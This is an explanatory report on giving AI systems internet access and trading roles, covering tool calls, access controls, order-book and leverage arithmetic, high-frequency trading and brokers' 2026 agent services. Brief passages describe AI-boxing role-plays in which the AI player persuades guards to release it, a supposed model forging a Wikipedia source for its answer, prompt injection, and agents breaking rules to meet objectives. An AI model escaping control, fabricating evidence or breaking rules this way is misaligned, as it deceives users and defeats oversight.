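# Internet access and market-trading roles for AI systems: incentives and risks

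## What does it mean to give an AI system internet access or a trading role?

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. By itself, a language model can describe how to book a flight or sell a share, but it can't do either because it only produces text. Developers enable it to take such actions by connecting it to other software.

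Internet access means that an AI system can connect to outside computers. A trading role is any part an AI system plays in trading, from research and advice to placing orders on its own. The two overlap, since an order to a broker is a message to an outside computer. Both come in degrees, so a conclusion about a model that reads news pages may not apply to one that can spend its user's money.

### From text to action

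A model acts on the outside world through tool calls. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a fixed format for its inputs. When the model outputs a request in that format, ordinary software runs the operation and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

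Suppose a user types "Sell 50 of my shares if the price is above $100." The model first outputs a request for the current price. The software fetches the price, $101.20, and sends it back to the model along with the whole conversation. The model then outputs a request to sell 50 shares, which the software passes to the broker. Once the confirmation comes back, the model tells the user that the sale went through. This last output contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

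The loop can run without a person, but a developer can make the software wait for the user's approval before it runs the second request. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step, so the same model can be a chatbot in one program and an agent in another. The model's tools also limit what it can do. A model with no tool for placing orders cannot place one, though this protection is weaker if the model has a general tool, such as a web browser or a command line, that can perform many kinds of operations.

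Developers once had to build each of these connections separately. Many now use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. A company that wants to open its service to AI systems runs a "server", a program that lists the available tools and carries out calls to them. Any AI application that supports the standard can use the server, so a broker needs to build only one instead of a separate connection for each assistant. In July 2026, the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Claude's directory listed more than 950 servers at that time, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

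The standard has little control over what happens across the connection. Its specification requires an application to get the user's consent before calling any tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and applications can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. But the labels are only hints, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) point out that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. For a firm guarantee, they recommend network controls or a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage software can do.

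### Degrees of network access

The lowest degree of internet access is none, which leaves the model with only its training and what the user types. In OpenAI's developer tools, the model cannot change this setting. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, search stays off unless the developer includes it, and asking for a search in the prompt does not turn it on.

At the next level of access, the software searches stored copies of web pages without contacting the live internet. OpenAI warns that these copies may be missing, incomplete or older than the live page, which matters much more for a question about a share price than for one about history. Reading live pages removes the delay, and the developer can still restrict access, for instance to a list of up to 100 approved websites.

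Everything described so far is read access, which only lets a system fetch information. Write access lets it change something outside itself, such as by posting a message, editing a record or sending an order. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* shows how a developer can separate the two. Codex, the company's programming agent, has no internet access by default while it works. A user who turns access on can restrict it to the types of web request that ask for information, and the software then blocks the types that submit, alter or delete it. But even a request to fetch a page includes an address, which can contain text, so an agent with only read access may still be able to send information out.

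An agent that takes logged-in actions works inside the user's accounts. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, can click buttons and fill in forms on websites where the user has signed in. The user types the password into a separate form that the model cannot see, but the session stays open for later tasks until it expires. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* adds that the system is meant to ask for confirmation before it makes a payment or takes another step that is hard to reverse.

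Giving an agent control of money moves that last check earlier. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard for purchases by AI agents, the user can sign a digital mandate in advance that sets a budget and the permitted payment methods. The agent may then make a purchase within those limits while the user is absent. The signature lets a merchant or bank verify afterwards what the user authorised, but not whether the purchase was sensible.

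### Degrees of trading role

Trading roles form a similar ladder. In a research role, the system summarises company reports or news and a person draws the conclusions. In an advisory role, it recommends a trade that a person may accept or reject. In an execution role, a person decides to sell, say, 100,000 shares by the end of the day, and the system chooses when to sell them and in what portions. At the top, the system trades on its own judgement, choosing what to buy or sell.

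The usual terms don't distinguish between the upper two rungs. "Algorithmic trading" covers both, since it means trading in which a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders. "Trade execution agents" also covers both. Ruppert, a senior official at FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, uses this term in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* for systems that analyse the market, generate strategies and carry out transactions, with varying human oversight. A system that generates its own strategies does far more than execute someone else's decision, so a figure for "AI in trading" means little unless it's clear which rung it counts.

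Products introduced in 2026 give AI systems different degrees of control over trading. Leverate (2026), which sells software to brokers, connects assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT to live trading accounts through the Model Context Protocol. The assistant prepares an order and restates its size, price and other terms, but the trader must approve the order before it reaches the market. The US broker Charles Schwab began a trial that lets traders connect an AI model to its systems but bars the model from moving client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase went further and let users connect an agent that trades on their behalf, as PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts* (2026) reported.

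These are mostly services for individual customers. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* counted at least ten brokers and vendors that connected agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026 alone. Banks and funds in the wholesale markets seemed more cautious, at least early in the year. Lambert (2026), in *AI in Markets*, summarised a February industry review which found that AI had become more embedded in trading processes but did not yet operate autonomously where firms deal with the market.

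How much a system may access and how much it may do unsupervised are separate questions. A research agent can run unsupervised for hours without access to any account, while an assistant with full access to an account may need approval for every order. UK regulators have therefore graded autonomy separately. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes their scale, which starts with a "tool" that has no initiative. An "assistant" plans a few steps but leaves execution to the user, and an "operator" completes a bounded task once authorised. The highest levels are "collaborator" and "autonomous actor". Leverate's product looks like an assistant on this scale, while an agent that trades within limits its owner set in advance is closer to an operator.

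### Three kinds of automated trader

The programs that fill these roles work in different ways. The oldest kind follows fixed rules. For example, a programmer writes "if the price falls 3% below its average of the past 20 days, sell half the holding", and the program does so even when selling is a bad decision. Anyone with the code can read the rule in advance, but it is much harder to predict what happens when a thousand such programs interact.

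Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, replaces the written rule with a goal. The designer specifies what the program can observe (recent prices, its current holding), what it can do (buy, sell, wait) and a numerical reward, such as the profit after each step. The program tries actions, usually in a simulated market at first, and shifts towards those that brought more reward. Typically it aims for the largest expected value of

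r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a dollar of profit two steps after the first counts as 81 cents. A program of this kind may end up selling after a 3% fall, or buying. No one wrote that behaviour down, and it depends on the reward and on the markets the program met in training.

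A language-model agent is first trained on general text and receives its task in ordinary words. It can read the news story behind the 3% fall, look up the company's debts with a tool call, and then place an order. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies of such agents and related systems and divides the typical design into four parts: perception of market information, memory of earlier events, reasoning, and execution. It contrasts this design with conventional machine-learning models in finance, which forecast a price or return that other software or people then act on. In 80 of the studies, the system made trading decisions, which the researchers tested on historical data, in a simulation or in a live market.

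A language-model agent also writes out reasons for its trades. This makes it look more transparent than a reinforcement learner, but Xia and colleagues caution that matching the stated reasons to what the system did takes deliberate engineering. Each tool call adds a round trip between model and software, which makes language models too slow to compete directly in high-frequency trading, where success depends on reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second. In a mixed design, a language model can instead write a fixed-rule program, or set its limits each morning, and let the program make the fast trades.

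### The order book

On most modern exchanges, all these traders deal through the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell an asset at stated prices. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, for example "buy 300 shares at $100.00 or less". If no one will trade on those terms, the order waits in the book. A market order has no price limit and trades at once against the best offers in the book.

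Here is an invented book for one share:

| Side | Price | Number of shares |
|---|---:|---:|
| Offers to sell | $100.20 | 500 |
| Offers to sell | $100.10 | 300 |
| Offers to buy | $100.00 | 300 |
| Offers to buy | $99.90 | 200 |
| Offers to buy | $99.50 | 300 |
| Offers to buy | $98.00 | 400 |
| Offers to buy | $96.00 | 800 |

The spread is the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. In this book it is 10 cents, or about 10 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of one per cent). Many of the waiting orders in a real book come from market makers, traders who continually offer both to buy and to sell and earn the spread. A market maker who buys at $100.00 and sells at $100.10 makes 10 cents a share, as long as the price does not drop in between. When the risk of a drop grows, market makers widen their spread or cancel their orders.

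Liquidity is how much of an asset can be traded quickly without moving its price much. The book above is thin, with only 500 shares of buying interest within 10 cents of the best price. Suppose someone sends a market order to sell 1,200 shares. The first 300 sell at $100.00, the next 200 at $99.90, the next 300 at $99.50 and the last 400 at $98.00. The seller receives $119,030, an average of $99.19 a share, and the last traded price has fallen by 2% although no one has learned anything new about the company. If buyers had been bidding for 5,000 shares at $100.00, the same order would not have moved the price. A limit order at $99.50 would also have reduced the fall, because it would have sold 800 shares and left the other 400 waiting in the book.

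The fall can now spread through leverage, which means taking a position larger than one's own money by borrowing or using derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). Another investor holds 1,000 of these shares, bought at $100 with $10,000 of savings and a $90,000 loan from a broker. The broker values the holding at the last traded price and requires the investor's stake to be at least 9% of that value. At $98, the shares are worth $98,000 and the stake has fallen to $8,000, or 8.2%, so the broker's software starts to sell the shares.

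If the broker could sell at $98, selling 93 shares would restore the 9%. But the large order has used up every offer to buy at that price, and the best one left is $96. The first forced sale therefore lowers the last price to $96, which reduces the stake to $6,000 and means the broker must sell 306 shares instead of 93. A 4% fall in price has cost the investor 40% of the original savings. Another investor, who put up 12% of the purchase price and borrowed the rest, would have passed the broker's test at $98 but fails it at $96, so the broker sells that holding next, with buy orders left for only 494 shares.

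This arithmetic is the same whether a person, a fixed rule or a language-model agent sent the first order. Even if buyers return and the price is back at $100 within minutes, as in a flash crash, the first investor has still sold 306 shares at $96.

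## Why do developers connect AI systems to the internet?

An AI system with no connection to outside computers could not have sent any of the orders in that example. Some researchers once hoped that developers would keep powerful AI systems disconnected, so that the systems would only answer questions and people would decide how to act on the answers. Developers have mostly connected their systems instead, because a connected system can do more and brings in more money.

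### The proposal to keep AI isolated

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, wrote a dialogue in 2002 in which one speaker proposes running an AI on sealed hardware, with a single communication channel to its programmers, until they believe it is safe. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied a version of this proposal in a 2012 paper on "Oracle AI". *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines an oracle as an AI that only answers questions.

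If an AI is isolated and people carry out every action, they can check each answer first, and a bad answer does little damage until someone acts on it. Bostrom thought an oracle could be useful even if its goals differed from its owner's, so developers may not need to get its goals right. As Gwern recounts in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar case for "tool AI", with Google Maps as the example. The software works out the best route and displays it, and the driver can ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually separate these two steps and leave the second to a person.

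Yudkowsky objected that a far more intelligent AI could talk the people at the other end of the channel into releasing it. To test this, he played the AI in private text chats with people who acted as its guards and had said they would refuse to release it. According to LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing*, Yudkowsky ran five of these role-plays and Justin Corwin ran 26, and the guard agreed to release the AI in many but not all of them. The results are weak evidence about a real system, and Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence". The guards in his first two tests stood to gain only $10 or $20 by refusing, and the participants kept the conversations secret.

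A second objection, which does not depend on persuasion, is that complete isolation makes an AI useless. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete as "safe, but useless". To get a new technology out of the AI, someone has to follow instructions that they don't fully understand, and the AI then affects the world through that person. Bostrom had already accepted that an isolated AI must still interact with the world to be useful, according to *Superintelligence 13*, another summary from the same reading group.

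An AI system without internet access can still be useful for work where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, a mathematical proof that ordinary software can verify is just as valuable if it comes from an isolated system. Isolation is a much bigger drawback for tasks such as booking a flight.

Gwern expects demand for AI systems that act to prevail over demand for systems that only advise, because people would rather be driven somewhere than given excellent directions. Internet access also improves a system's answers, since the system can choose what to look up next. And a system that can act can always decline to, so with enough training it should do at least as well as one that can only advise. This comparison covers only ability and leaves out the harm a wrong action could cause. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to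 systems that act, but expects the pressure for it to remain.

### From WebGPT to browser agents

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a text-only browser. At each step, the model received a summary of the question and the current page, and replied with one command, such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage. After at most 100 actions, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. The researchers trained it on about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser and about 16,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. In tests on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", human judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

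The same paper discusses the risks of live web access, which WebGPT had during both training and use. The model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. The researchers wrote that if it had been able to fill in forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that training would probably have reinforced this behavior if the model had stumbled on it. They judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low because the model was weak and could do so little in the browser. But they wanted the burden of proof for safety to rise as models became more capable, "even at train time".

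In 2023, OpenAI began to offer its customers web access. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) gives two reasons: a model's training data goes out of date and is the same for every user, and a model on its own can only produce text. Plugins connected ChatGPT to outside services, at first those of companies such as Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable. OpenAI says users had asked for plugins since ChatGPT's launch.

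OpenAI kept some of the caution it had shown with WebGPT. ChatGPT's new browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and a separate tool that ran the model's code had no internet access. The company conceded that this made the code tool less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff". Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or carry out prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI system will read it in order to change what the system does. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* criticised the launch for giving future AI systems easy access to the real world. It also noted that, about a week later, Anthropic connected its model to more than 5,000 apps through the automation service Zapier.

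An agent that operates a browser can in principle use any website made for people, while a plugin works only where a company has built one. In early 2024, such agents were still research projects. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) tested one on live websites, but the researchers checked every action by hand before it ran because they had noticed that the agent might do harm. In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer by reading screenshots and sending mouse clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI released its browser agent, Operator, in January 2025.

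By 2026, developers were designing models to work online. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists researching online and "moving across tools" among the model's purposes. ChatGPT's cloud browser now fills in forms, which the 2023 version avoided, and Claude's directory offers hundreds of connections to outside services.

Even the closed environments in which specialists test dangerous software may get internet access. TNW (2026) reported a debate in August over whether to allow controlled access, since a test in isolation may misjudge what a model could do in a real attack. One advocate of access, the head of the testing firm Irregular, has an interest in the outcome, because the firm's configuration errors had let models reach the internet during tests.

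### How much does access help?

A model needs internet access to report events that happened after its training data was collected, such as this morning's news. But a search tool does not guarantee a right answer. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes daily tests in February 2026 of models from Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, all with web search. Researchers asked them questions based on BBC News reports in six languages. The models could struggle to find the right information. They also had to handle mistakes in the question, such as a wrong name, and extract the right facts from the page they found.

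The web also contains falsehoods that a model may repeat. When Nakano and colleagues asked WebGPT whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. GPT-3, which had no web access, declined to comment.

Access can also replace guessing. A model that doesn't know a fact can admit this or make up an answer, and Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of which it does. The questions cover fields such as business, law and health, and the models have to answer from memory, without tools. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right:

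hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the test, reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. On a revised set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports the lowest rate, 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads overall, with 79% of the questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. Even the leading model could therefore still gain a lot from looking things up.

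In 2025, OpenAI tested its GPT-5 models and several older ones with and without browsing. One of the tests, FActScore, checks biographies claim by claim. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows error rates between 3.7% and 37.7% on this test, depending on the model, while its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows rates between 1.0% and 5.7%. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because the first includes two extra models, but the difference is large. It was much smaller on questions about general concepts, where the highest error rate was 5.9% without browsing and 4.5% with it. Browsing seems to help most with details that a model is unlikely to remember.

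Models also did substantially better on search tasks than on memory tasks in a Google benchmark, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks.

Models that can browse the internet still differ in how reliable they are in everyday use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows at least one major false claim in 22.0% of responses from the older model o3 and in 4.8% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. Both models could browse, so internet access alone cannot explain the improvement.

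AI systems need access to outside software to work in it. AutomationBench-AA, for example, gives models tasks in simulated business applications, which they could not complete without a connection to those applications. It scores the share of each task's objectives that a model completes without breaking the rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 69% in September 2026, compared with 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis. But a business would still have to deal with the other 31%, and an agent that breaks a rule to complete an objective may do more harm than one that leaves it undone.

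The broadest measurement concerns tasks that people do for pay. GDPval-AA gives models a web browser and a command line, and sets them tasks from 44 occupations. Judges compare pairs of results without knowing who produced them, and the comparisons become ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1,000 points and gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1,818. On the standard Elo formula, the side with a lead of d points should win this share of comparisons:

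1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 818 points implies an expected win rate of about 99%. This suggests that connected models can produce work of commercial value, but the judges were other AI models, which may not value the same things as a paying client. The ratings also don't include the same models without a browser, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from web access.

### Who earns, and who bears the risk?

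Developers benefit directly from all of these gains. OpenAI offered plugins first to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, its paid version, which gave other users a reason to subscribe. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI that can read a user's email and search the web generates more profit, and gives Microsoft and Apple as examples of companies building such systems into their products. Users' requests for plugins suggest that they benefit too.

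The costs of internet access also fall on others, including publishers. When ChatGPT answers a question from a news site, the reader may never visit the site, which then loses advertising income on an article it paid for. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that browsing could affect everyone who publishes on the web. The Decoder observed at the time that the company had no solution beyond letting websites block the tool.

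Users suffer the consequences of the remaining errors, and internet access can make those errors harder to notice. Nakano and colleagues warned that WebGPT's citations made its answers look more authoritative, so people might rely on them too much. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are wrong and a user catches half of the errors by checking. If web access cuts the share of wrong answers to 4%, but the user trusts the citations and stops checking, undetected errors fall only from 5% to 4% of answers.

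When an agent can make purchases, the online shop gains a sale and people have a reason to pay the developer for the agent. If the agent orders the wrong thing, the user pays for it unless the shop takes it back. When an agent does paid work, an employer saves on wages and the developer collects fees, but a client who relies on a faulty report from the agent may bear the loss. The people who used to do the work may lose income even when the report is good.

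Some of the risk of connecting an AI system to the internet falls on people who had no say in the decision, such as those who receive fraudulent emails from an agent and the companies whose computers AI models have entered during tests. Economists use the word "externality" for a loss that a decision imposes on others. A developer that compares only its own revenue with its own losses will therefore tend to grant more access than it would if it also had to pay for everyone else's losses.

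### What do restrictions cost?

Developers can give an AI system limited access to the internet. A model limited to stored copies of web pages may get a tax rule wrong if the rule changed last week. An accountant could solve that problem by giving the model live access to only the tax authority's website.

Such lists of permitted sites work well when the user knows in advance where the answers are. A journalist following up a rumour does not know this, and the agent cannot follow leads to sites missing from the list. A list also controls only which sites an agent visits. If a permitted site publishes comments from strangers, the agent may still read text that someone wrote to mislead it.

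A browser that can only fetch pages, like the one ChatGPT had in 2023, is as useful for research as one that can also fill in forms, but it cannot complete tasks such as booking a flight. It can find the cheapest flight, but the user has to enter the passenger details and pay. This is a small nuisance for someone who books one flight a year, but for a company that books 200 trips a month, filling in the forms may be most of the work it wanted to hand over.

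Requiring approval before each action lets the agent do everything, but it takes up someone's time. If an agent needs 50 steps of six seconds each to plan and book a trip, the task takes five minutes. If the user takes ten seconds to approve each step, it takes more than 13 minutes, and the user has to sit through all of it. Approving only the payment adds ten seconds to the original five minutes.

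Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to show that the faster an AI agent is, the more its owner gains by removing human approval. If approval takes up half the time of a process, no improvement in the AI can make the whole process more than twice as fast. If it takes up a tenth of the time, the limit is ten times as fast.

Frequent requests may also make each approval a weaker safeguard. Gwern points out that people check a system's answers less as they come to trust it, and someone who has approved 49 harmless steps may not read the fiftieth. This is a good reason to save approvals for payments, deletions and other steps that are hard to undo, as ChatGPT's cloud browser is meant to do. The software then has to recognise those steps. OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-5.5 cover both user confirmations and accidental destruction of data.

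If the user signs a budget in advance, as in the Agent Payments Protocol, the agent doesn't have to wait for approval of each purchase. The agent can waste no more than the budget, but nobody checks individual purchases before the money leaves the account.

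## Why do traders and brokers hand decisions to machines?

Traders stopped approving every order long before language models existed. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions. By 2021, most major markets were almost entirely electronic, according to *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). Speed is the best-known reason for the change, but many firms that automate have no chance of being the fastest. They automate to pay less for large orders, employ fewer traders, watch the market at all hours or forecast prices better.

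### Large orders and small desks

A fund that sells a lot of shares at once gets a lower average price because its order uses up the best offers to buy. The seller of 1,200 shares in the earlier example received $119,030. An execution program would have split the order. If it had made four sales of 300 shares at $100.00, waiting after each one for new buyers at that price, the seller would have received $120,000, or $970 more. The saving isn't guaranteed, since the price may fall for other reasons while the program waits. A person could also split the order by hand, but a program can do it for hundreds of orders at once and time each portion by the clock or by how much others are trading.

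A-Team Insight reported that a large majority of investment firms' orders, by number, now pass from the portfolio manager to brokers' algorithms and back with little manual work. The share by value could be much lower, because the orders people still handle may be the largest.

Automation also saves labour. Masaya Okoshi, a bond trader at Wellington Management, told a conference panel that trading 500 bonds once took three to five hours and now takes 30 minutes, as Barnes (2026) reported in *FILS US 2026*. On the same panel, Daniel Blonshteyn of JP Morgan's wealth management business said that about 80% of his desk's trades go through without anyone touching them. The desk was handling four times as many trades with half as many people. If both changes happened over the same period, each remaining trader covers about eight times as many trades.

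AI agents could take this further. One executive in Risk.net's *AI could shrink trader roles* wondered whether firms would soon prefer eight agents, one AI engineer and one risk manager to ten traders. Some traders think automation has already gone too far. Karim Awenat, a head of trading at the fund manager Invesco, complained in The TRADE's *Automation cannot replace human traders, experts stress* that firms had used it as "a stick to beat traders to do more volume with less". He said this had left desks short of staff, especially juniors. An understaffed desk may struggle to take over when the software fails, and that risk doesn't show up in a firm's accounts until a failure happens.

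Programs can also trade while people are busy with other things. Brian Rubin, who runs US bond trading at T. Rowe Price, told the same panel as Okoshi that automation lets a trader sit in a meeting without missing a trade. This may appeal even more to a private investor with a full-time job, particularly in cryptocurrencies, which trade through the night.

Investment firms have turned to language models in the hope of better forecasts. Man Group, a large hedge fund manager, has trained agents to search 40 years of data for "predictors" of investment performance, according to FIA (2026), a trade body for the derivatives industry. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, says Man Group's AlphaGPT system generates trading ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on past prices.

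Testing more ideas also produces more false discoveries. If researchers test 1,000 worthless ideas and accept any result that luck would produce only one time in 20, about 50 will pass. Man Group's agents work alongside human researchers, who can reject a pattern that makes no economic sense, but only live trading can show whether the remaining forecasts are any good.

### The race to be first

In high-frequency trading, a person has no time to approve each order. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the design of modern exchanges for the race to be fastest. An exchange accepts orders at any instant and processes them one at a time, in order of arrival, so when several firms react to the same news, one must come first, however small the gap.

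Suppose a market maker in New York offers to sell shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index at $100.10 each. In Chicago, the price of futures on the same index, which are contracts to buy or sell it at a later date, jumps, and the fund's shares are now worth $100.50. The $100.10 offer is now stale, meaning it reflects old information.

The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, but other fast firms have seen the same jump and send orders to buy at $100.10. If one of their orders arrives before the cancellation, its sender gains 40 cents a share at the market maker's expense, despite having the same information as the others. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or "sniping".

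Equal speed doesn't protect the market maker, who has to beat every sniper, while only one sniper has to beat the market maker. With ten equally fast firms, one of them the market maker, the cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. Budish and colleagues built a model of what this does to the spread, and its core fits in one line. Let L be the total amount at stake in stale prices each day, N the number of equally fast firms, and R the market maker's daily income from the spread that ordinary investors pay. On average the market maker loses L × (N − 1)/N to snipers, and each sniper gains L/N. Any of these firms can choose either role, so both must pay equally well:

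R − L × (N − 1)/N = L/N

This simplifies to R = L. The market maker has to set a spread wide enough to collect the whole prize from ordinary investors, no matter how many fast firms compete for it.

The firms would also be better off if they all stopped investing in speed, but none can afford to stop alone. Imagine two equally fast firms that share a prize of $10 million a year. A faster data link costs $3 million a year, and a firm that has it wins every race against one that doesn't. The first firm's annual profit then depends on both decisions:

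| First firm's decision | Rival does not buy the link | Rival buys the link |
|---|---:|---:|
| Does not buy | $5 million | $0 |
| Buys | $7 million | $2 million |

Each firm earns more by buying the faster link, whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then earns $2 million instead of $5 million, and they are as evenly matched as before. Investors still pay $10 million, but the firms now spend $6 million of it on data links. When someone offers an even faster link, the firms face the same choice again. Real firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space on the rooftops of exchanges.

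Budish and colleagues estimated that one such trade, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index, offered profits of about $75 million a year. Between 2005 and 2011, competition cut the typical duration of a price gap from 97 thousandths of a second to seven, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. They propose replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, perhaps ten a second, in which arriving a few millionths of a second earlier would rarely matter.

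One trade cannot show how much the race costs the whole market, and an order book doesn't record the failed messages of traders who lose. Aquilina and colleagues obtained those messages with help from the UK's financial regulator, where two of the researchers worked. The regulator required the London Stock Exchange to hand over its message records, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. The records covered about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went after the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

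The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by five to ten millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the runner-up's but won because of small random delays inside the exchange. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them.

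The average race was worth only about £2. Averaged over all trading outside the races, the cost came to 0.53 basis points, or about 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. That is negligible for a household, but a pension fund that trades £1 billion of shares loses about £53,000. The average spread was just over three basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%.

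The estimated total prize in races to trade first is about £60 million a year in the UK and roughly $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is much less certain because it assumes that other markets resemble London. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. It also leaves out bonds, currencies and futures, and the data are more than ten years old.

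### What other investors gained

Investors pay less to trade than they did when people set the prices. It's hard to tell whether algorithms caused the drop in costs, since they may have moved into markets where trading was already getting cheaper.

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used a change at the New York Stock Exchange to isolate the effect of algorithms on the spread. People called specialists used to publish the best available prices there by hand. In early 2003 the exchange automated this, moving shares to the new system in stages. Algorithms then received faster information about the shares that had moved, and algorithmic trading in those shares increased. Because the exchange's schedule determined when each share moved, the researchers could separate the effect of algorithms from coincidence.

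Hendershott and colleagues report that spreads narrowed, particularly for large companies, and that market makers lost less to traders who knew more than they did. A likely explanation is that a program can correct an out-of-date price sooner than a person can, and so can afford to offer a better one. Firms also use this speed to trade against other firms' out-of-date prices before they are corrected.

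This is good evidence that algorithms lowered trading costs in 2003, at least for large companies, but weaker evidence about the later race for speed, in which firms now compete over millionths and even billionths of a second. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come by the mid-2000s. Investors saved money when computers replaced specialists, but they may not save any more when a firm cuts its reaction time from ten millionths of a second to five.

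### Brokers open their customers' accounts

Language-model agents are too slow for these races, so brokers offer them for other purposes. Public, a US broker, introduced its agents on 31 March 2026. A customer describes a strategy in ordinary words and approves it once, and the agent carries it out from then on. According to Inskip's comparison of brokers, *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (2026), Public does not alert customers or wait for their confirmation before a trade. Customers also cannot cap what their agent spends.

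Robinhood followed on 27 May with a service for agents from other companies. Robinhood (2026) suggests that an agent could rebalance a long-term portfolio, or buy shares after a sharp fall and sell them when the price recovers. The service began with shares and has since added options and cryptocurrencies. The agent can trade only in a separate account, which protects the money in the customer's other accounts. But Inskip found that a connected agent can still read the balances, holdings and order history of every Robinhood account the customer has.

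Inskip tests 14 brokers, and by 2 November seven of them ran their own servers for AI agents. All seven servers launched in 2026, starting with TradeStation's in January. Four of the other brokers, including Fidelity, had no public interface that an AI tool could use.

The seven brokers give agents very different amounts of freedom:

| Broker | Who sends the order? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | The customer, unless the customer qualifies for autonomous trading | Autonomous agents trade only with cash set aside for them |
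| TradeStation | The agent, after the customer approves the order | The account's existing trading permissions |
| Webull | The customer confirms orders from the hosted server; agents on the customer's own computer can trade directly | Caps on order size, a list of permitted shares, a read-only mode |
| tastytrade | The agent, after a trial run of the same order | A $50,000 default cap on an order's effect on buying power |
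| Robinhood | The agent, unless the customer turns on approvals | A separate account |
| Moomoo | The agent or the customer, as the customer chooses | No separate account |
| Public | The agent | An optional separate account, no spending cap |

These terms change quickly, with some brokers tightening them and others loosening them. Webull began requiring confirmation on its hosted server in September, and Robinhood has added an approval setting, though it's off by default for outside agents. Interactive Brokers started with the strictest rule and relaxed it in October for customers who had approved at least ten AI-drafted trades over two weeks.

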